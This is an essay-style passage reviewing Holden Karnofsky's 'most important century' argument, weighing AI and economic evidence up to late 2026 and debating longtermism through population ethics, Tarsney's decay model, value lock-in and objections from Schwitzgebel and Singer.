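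Transformative AI would not automatically make this the most important century. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) gives odds for two senses of the phrase. If transformative AI arrives this century, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 25% chance that the century also shapes a stable galactic civilisation. If the chance of transformative AI arriving this century is two thirds, the overall chances are at least one third and one sixth.

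Both results are far above 1.2%, but they don't depend on the growth limit and would be the same if the economy could grow at 2% forever. They also rely on the forecast for 2100, and using the 20% from semi-informative priors instead of Karnofsky's two thirds lowers them to 10% and 5%. If importance means the chance to influence how AI turns out, an earlier century may have been more important, for instance the twentieth, with its world wars and the Cold War.

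### The evidence by late 2026

Karnofsky returned to the subject in *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. Extrapolating the whole history of growth suggests an explosion, he said, but "You could also expect things to collapse." He also said that each researcher seems to achieve less as a field matures because earlier researchers made the easiest discoveries. A great many more minds, possibly artificial ones, might outweigh this. He said the threshold to watch for is AI that can do the work of the best human AI research teams, because it could then improve AI very quickly.

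AI has since moved a long way in that direction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

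*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested something closer to Karnofsky's threshold. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks are a small part of what a research team does, but one might have expected people to remain better than AI at choosing the right experiment for longer.

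The economy shows nothing comparable. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026), which is fast for a rich country but far from 30%. Some of that growth came from building AI infrastructure, which adds to output even if the AI never makes anyone more productive. Output per hour grew only 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026).

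These figures are weak evidence against Karnofsky, who in 2021 put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at only a little over 10% and so would have expected an ordinary economy in 2026. They are stronger evidence against a literal reading of Roodman's curve, although they cover only one country and not the whole world, as his curve does.

Forecasters who expect a longer wait still give dates well inside this century. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of long timelines, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation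 is at least as demanding a standard as transformative AI, yet Erdil's 2040 median is 20 years earlier than the date by which Karnofsky gave transformative AI even odds.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer a reason why the mathematics and the productivity figures look so different. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results, such as proofs, and its performance on open-ended tasks. *TasteVal* fits this second point less well, since its tasks were open-ended. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about organisations, an explosion in the next few years is unlikely. But 2100 is 74 years away, so a change that took institutions several decades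 to absorb could still happen this century.

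## Judging whether the distant future should guide choices now

Karnofsky's altruistic reason for caring about the distant future has three premises: people count equally whenever they live, far more people will live in the future than are alive now, and some of what people do today will affect those future lives in predictable ways. Together, they support longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or matter most, in deciding what to do now.

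The first premise requires only that a person's date of birth makes no difference to how much their welfare counts. The second is a forecast, and it doesn't require humanity's survival to be likely. In his later dialogue *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, Karnofsky supposes that a quintillion people (10^18) will exist if humanity avoids extinction. Even if the chance of this is only 1%, the expected number of future people is about a million times the number alive today.

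### Whether it is good to add people

Someone could accept both premises and still doubt that it is good to bring more people into existence. They might think that a child born in the year 3000 matters as much as a child born today, but see no loss if nobody is born in 3000. This doubt matters most when judging extinction, because nearly all the people extinction would "affect" would never exist.

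In Karnofsky's dialogue between two versions of himself, the non-utilitarian one thinks that adding people with decent lives is neither good nor bad. The utilitarian one asks him to imagine 5 billion future people whose lives rate 8 out of 10. Raising them to 8.1 and adding another 5 billion people at 7 should be an improvement if the extra people are neutral. Moving everyone to 8 then also seems better, because the worse-off half gains much more than the other half loses. The result is the original world with twice as many people, so adding people was apparently good.

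The non-utilitarian replies that adding up welfare has a worse implication. It would make a world of 10^18 people in horrible suffering better than one of 10^18 happy people, as long as the first world also contained enough people whose lives were just worth living. Karnofsky remains torn. If these were the only arguments for reducing existential risk, he would give it a chunk of a $1 billion budget, but probably not most.

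The philosopher Nick Beckstead thinks the argument doesn't need this premise. In a 2014 email exchange, *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he imagines that badly managed climate change makes the future 1% worse forever. In a large enough civilisation, that loss could outweigh any short-term consideration, even for someone who doesn't think creating a life is nearly as good as saving one. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, similarly argues that longtermism follows from a broad range of moral views.

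Karnofsky agreed with Beckstead about the far future but not about extinction. He replied that if a 1% improvement is so valuable, that seems to favour making people better off in general over preventing disasters. He preferred to value preventing extinction as much as saving about five times the world's current population, which he thought led to most of the same conclusions as an astronomically larger number.

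Beckstead at first thought this modest figure would make building refuges against global disasters obviously foolish, but he changed his mind when he did the calculation. With a population of 10 billion, preventing extinction would be worth 50 billion lives. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a $1 billion refuge cuts that risk by a thousandth, the refuge saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, which would compete with the best health charities. Beckstead doubted that refuges would work so well, but his calculation shows that the size of the future may matter less than how far a given sum lowers the risk.

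### How long an effect lasts

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose that each year there is a chance r that some event cancels the effect of an action. The effect then lasts 1/r years on average. If r is 0.1%, the average is 1,000 years, and the chance that the effect survives for 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If r is 0.01%, the average is 10,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is 37%.

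For a choice now to change the distant future, both its result and what would have happened otherwise have to last. If a reform would have happened anyway a century later, achieving it now makes a difference for only a century, however long the reform lasts.

Uncertainty about r strengthens the longtermist's case. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%. An effect then has a 45% chance of lasting 10,000 years, because it will very probably survive if the lower rate is right. Using the average of the two rates, about 0.05%, would give a chance of only 0.6%.

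Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds this kind of decay into a model. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. For the alternative, reducing existential risk, he makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving those years would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2×10^-14.

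After those 1,000 years, "nullifying events" can cancel the benefit at a constant yearly rate r. These events can be negative, such as a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation anyway, or positive, such as the rise of another intelligent species that would have filled the gap if humans had died out.

If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit is roughly

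2×10^-14 × 6 billion ÷ r

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event every 83 million years. If humanity instead spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star, r only has to be below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. The table gives the value of the risk spending as a multiple of the value of the health spending.

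| Yearly chance r | Average duration | Humanity settles other stars | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

On Earth, making r ten times smaller makes the benefit ten times larger. With space settlement, it can make the benefit 10,000 times larger, because the effect lasts ten times as long and the settled region has time to grow to a thousand times the volume.

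Tarsney considers 0.000135 to be at the high end of plausible values for r, so he thinks the condition may well hold. But Ord's one in six risk for the next century is about 0.0018 a year, 13 times too high. The risk would have to fall far below Ord's estimate for the condition to hold with Tarsney's other figures. Many longtermists expect it to fall, partly because a disaster on one planet would no longer kill everyone once people settle others. Tarsney points out that settling space protects against asteroids much better than against hostile AI or engineered diseases, and that hardly anyone a century ago imagined the risks that worry people most today.

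His other figures are easy to dispute in the opposite direction. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support 100 times as much value as now, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to 0.006, above Ord's figure.

When Tarsney allows for uncertainty, the longtermist option comes out better. He gives space settlement at least a one in a thousand chance and, if it happens, gives a one in a thousand chance that r is one in a million or less. These probabilities make the risk spending at least 47 times as valuable as the health spending. But nearly all of that value comes from a one in a million scenario, in which the money has a 2×10^-14 chance of making any difference. Tarsney worries that this is fanaticism, meaning letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide everything. He concludes that the difficulty of predicting the far future is a serious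 but not fatal problem for longtermism, and that there is some reason to care about thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

Two of his assumptions favour longtermism. He adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, which settles the question about extra people in longtermism's favour, and he assumes that the money lowers the risk on balance. The second assumption is not always safe. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried that faster economic growth might do long-run harm by speeding up work on AI capabilities more than work on AI safety. They were unsure, but if it is hard to tell whether growth is good for the distant future, it will be hard to tell with many other things.

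### Preventing extinction and locking in values

Karnofsky thinks our choices could have effects lasting billions of years in two ways. One is by preventing an existential catastrophe. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that even extinction, seemingly the clearest case, would have a permanent effect. He thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. Claiming that they would be worse requires predicting how good different civilisations would be, as well as whether one will exist.

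The other way is lock-in, where a society's values or rulers become fixed for an extremely long time. Past rulers died and their successors wanted different things, but minds running as software need not age. In a footnote to the collected series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky adds that such minds might live in virtual environments that reset themselves whenever society was about to change in an unwanted way, for example if a particular religion was losing its dominance.

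Karnofsky admits in an appendix, *Weak point in “most important century”*, that his treatment of lock-in was one of the weakest parts of the series. He calls it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. He argues that advanced technology could greatly reduce the effects of ageing, population change and natural events, but that competition between societies might still prevent lock-in.

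MacAskill's essay goes into much more detail. Suppose a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AI with at least human ability to understand and enforce the constitution, puts it in charge of the police and army, and stores copies in many places. If later versions seem to drift from their original goals, the power can reload the first copy and check them against it. Competition might end because one power comes to dominate the world, or because star systems are so easy to defend that whoever settles them first can keep them.

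MacAskill also argues that lock-in could begin before any of this technology exists. A government that can hold power for 10 years might use them to secure another 20, then use those to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Assuming a constant r would badly underestimate how long such a regime could last. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of success. If every step lasts 10 years, getting through 10,000 years takes 1,000 successes in a row, which is practically impossible. If each step lasts twice as long as the one before, it takes only 10 successes, and the chance is 35%. Getting through a billion years takes 27, and the chance is about 6%.

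The doubling is an assumption, though, and history offers little support for it. MacAskill lists many rulers who tried to wipe out opposing beliefs, which shows that the motive is common, but most of their regimes are gone. He replies that past upheaval doesn't prove upheaval will continue forever, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot. This is a fair answer to someone who considers lock-in impossible, but it doesn't show how likely lock-in is. That depends mostly on whether AI becomes capable and controllable enough to enforce a ruler's wishes.

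MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how good the future might be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. A follow-up, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. Both estimates are judgements, not model outputs. Tarsney suggests that reforming institutions and values is less promising than reducing existential risk, because later generations can easily undo such reforms or achieve them themselves. If the estimates are roughly right, they also count against that suggestion.

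The follow-up also describes a case where the two aims conflict. A strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarianism would make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. Someone who cared only about survival would choose the government, which would make things worse on balance.

### The charge of speculation

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people should not reason about such distant effects at all. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), he considers the reply that they can do so humbly, by heavily discounting their guesses about the next billion years. He answers that the guesses still take effort and add error. He compares them to a horoscope, which would only worsen the decisions of someone who had already weighed the ordinary evidence. Even if the horoscope had some tiny predictive value, people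 who had gone to the trouble of consulting it would probably give it more than the tiny weight it deserved, especially if it favoured what they already wanted. Reasoning about billions of years invites rationalisation in the same way.

Schwitzgebel's objection is strong against letting billion-year estimates decide between two otherwise close options. It is weaker against planning for 10,000 years, because he objects to thinking about a billion years or more. Tarsney's comparison doesn't need such timescales either, because with space settlement and r at 0.001%, 99% of the benefit arrives within about a million years.

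Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, warned in his 2021 column *The Hinge of History* that when people view present problems in terms of extinction risk, those problems can seem almost insignificant, and almost anything that improves humanity's chances of survival can seem justified. Tarsney's table shows how this could happen. If reducing risk is worth 47 million times as much as public health, no realistic amount of present suffering can outweigh it. Singer still supports reducing extinction risk, but he favours ways of doing so that also help people alive now and in the near future.

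Karnofsky's essay offers two replies to the charge of speculation. The first is that looking for lasting effects is worthwhile even before anyone has found any. This answers Schwitzgebel's point about effort only if the search has some chance of success, and it doesn't answer Singer, because even an easy search can lead to policies that require sacrifices. The second is that taking the long view, as a billion-year-old observer would, corrects a bias towards the familiar. Schwitzgebel allows that such thinking might make people more open-minded, but he doesn't trust longtermists to judge this for themselves.

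Forecasts that come due within a few years could test whether the long view corrects a bias against strange-sounding predictions. Suppose that 10 out of 100 such predictions come true. A forecaster who dismisses them all might give each a 2% chance, for a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.096. If the long view raised the forecaster's estimates to 10%, the score would improve to 0.090. If it raised them to 40%, the score would worsen to 0.18, because the forecaster would now overestimate the chances by more than they had underestimated them. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning forecasters to take the long view and scoring the strange predictions that failed as well as those that came true. Even a good result would cover only years or decades. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

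### Karnofsky's earlier doubts

Karnofsky used to make some of these objections himself. In an email exchange, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) discuss why GiveWell recommended health charities in Africa rather than work on the far future. Karnofsky writes that he has read what people sent him about colonising the stars and remains "basically clueless". He says he understands the situation in Africa well enough to see how to do good there, but can't see how to do good for the far future. He compares himself to a dentist who wants to spend a week helping Africa but knows nothing about it, and who would do better to spend that week on dentistry.

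Yudkowsky objected that the charity that saves the most lives per dollar is very unlikely to also do the most for the distant future. Karnofsky replied that he was instead claiming that donors who have studied only which charity saves the most lives per dollar should act on what they know. Yudkowsky found this claim far more reasonable.

That July, in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), Karnofsky added that the people who did most for later generations, such as the developers of the steam engine, were mostly solving problems of their own time. He knew of few successes by people who had tried to plan for the distant future. This history is suggestive, but few people have seriously tried such planning, so there is little evidence to judge it by.

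In the same post, however, he accepted that most of the good people do may come through their effects on later generations, and he called reducing global catastrophic risks a promising area for philanthropy. But he refused to let one speculative argument overrule everything else. In the exchange with Beckstead, he said he would cap the influence of any such model and give it moderate weight. This approach is a sensible guard against the fanaticism that worries Tarsney and the neglect that worries Singer, though he admitted he had found it hard to defend in principle.

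Karnofsky later wrote, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that his views had changed "fairly dramatically" on the importance of risks from advanced AI and on how much to rely on metrics and feedback when choosing what to support. His moral views seem to have changed much less. In 2014 he already counted future people equally and was unsure whether creating a person is as good as saving one. But he had since come to think he understood a particular danger, which is what he had told the dentist to wait for.

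Karnofsky now says he would want to work on the largest of these risks even using modest estimates of how many people they affect, because he thinks they are very large and very neglected. If AI caused a catastrophe within a few decades, the people harmed would include most of those alive today.
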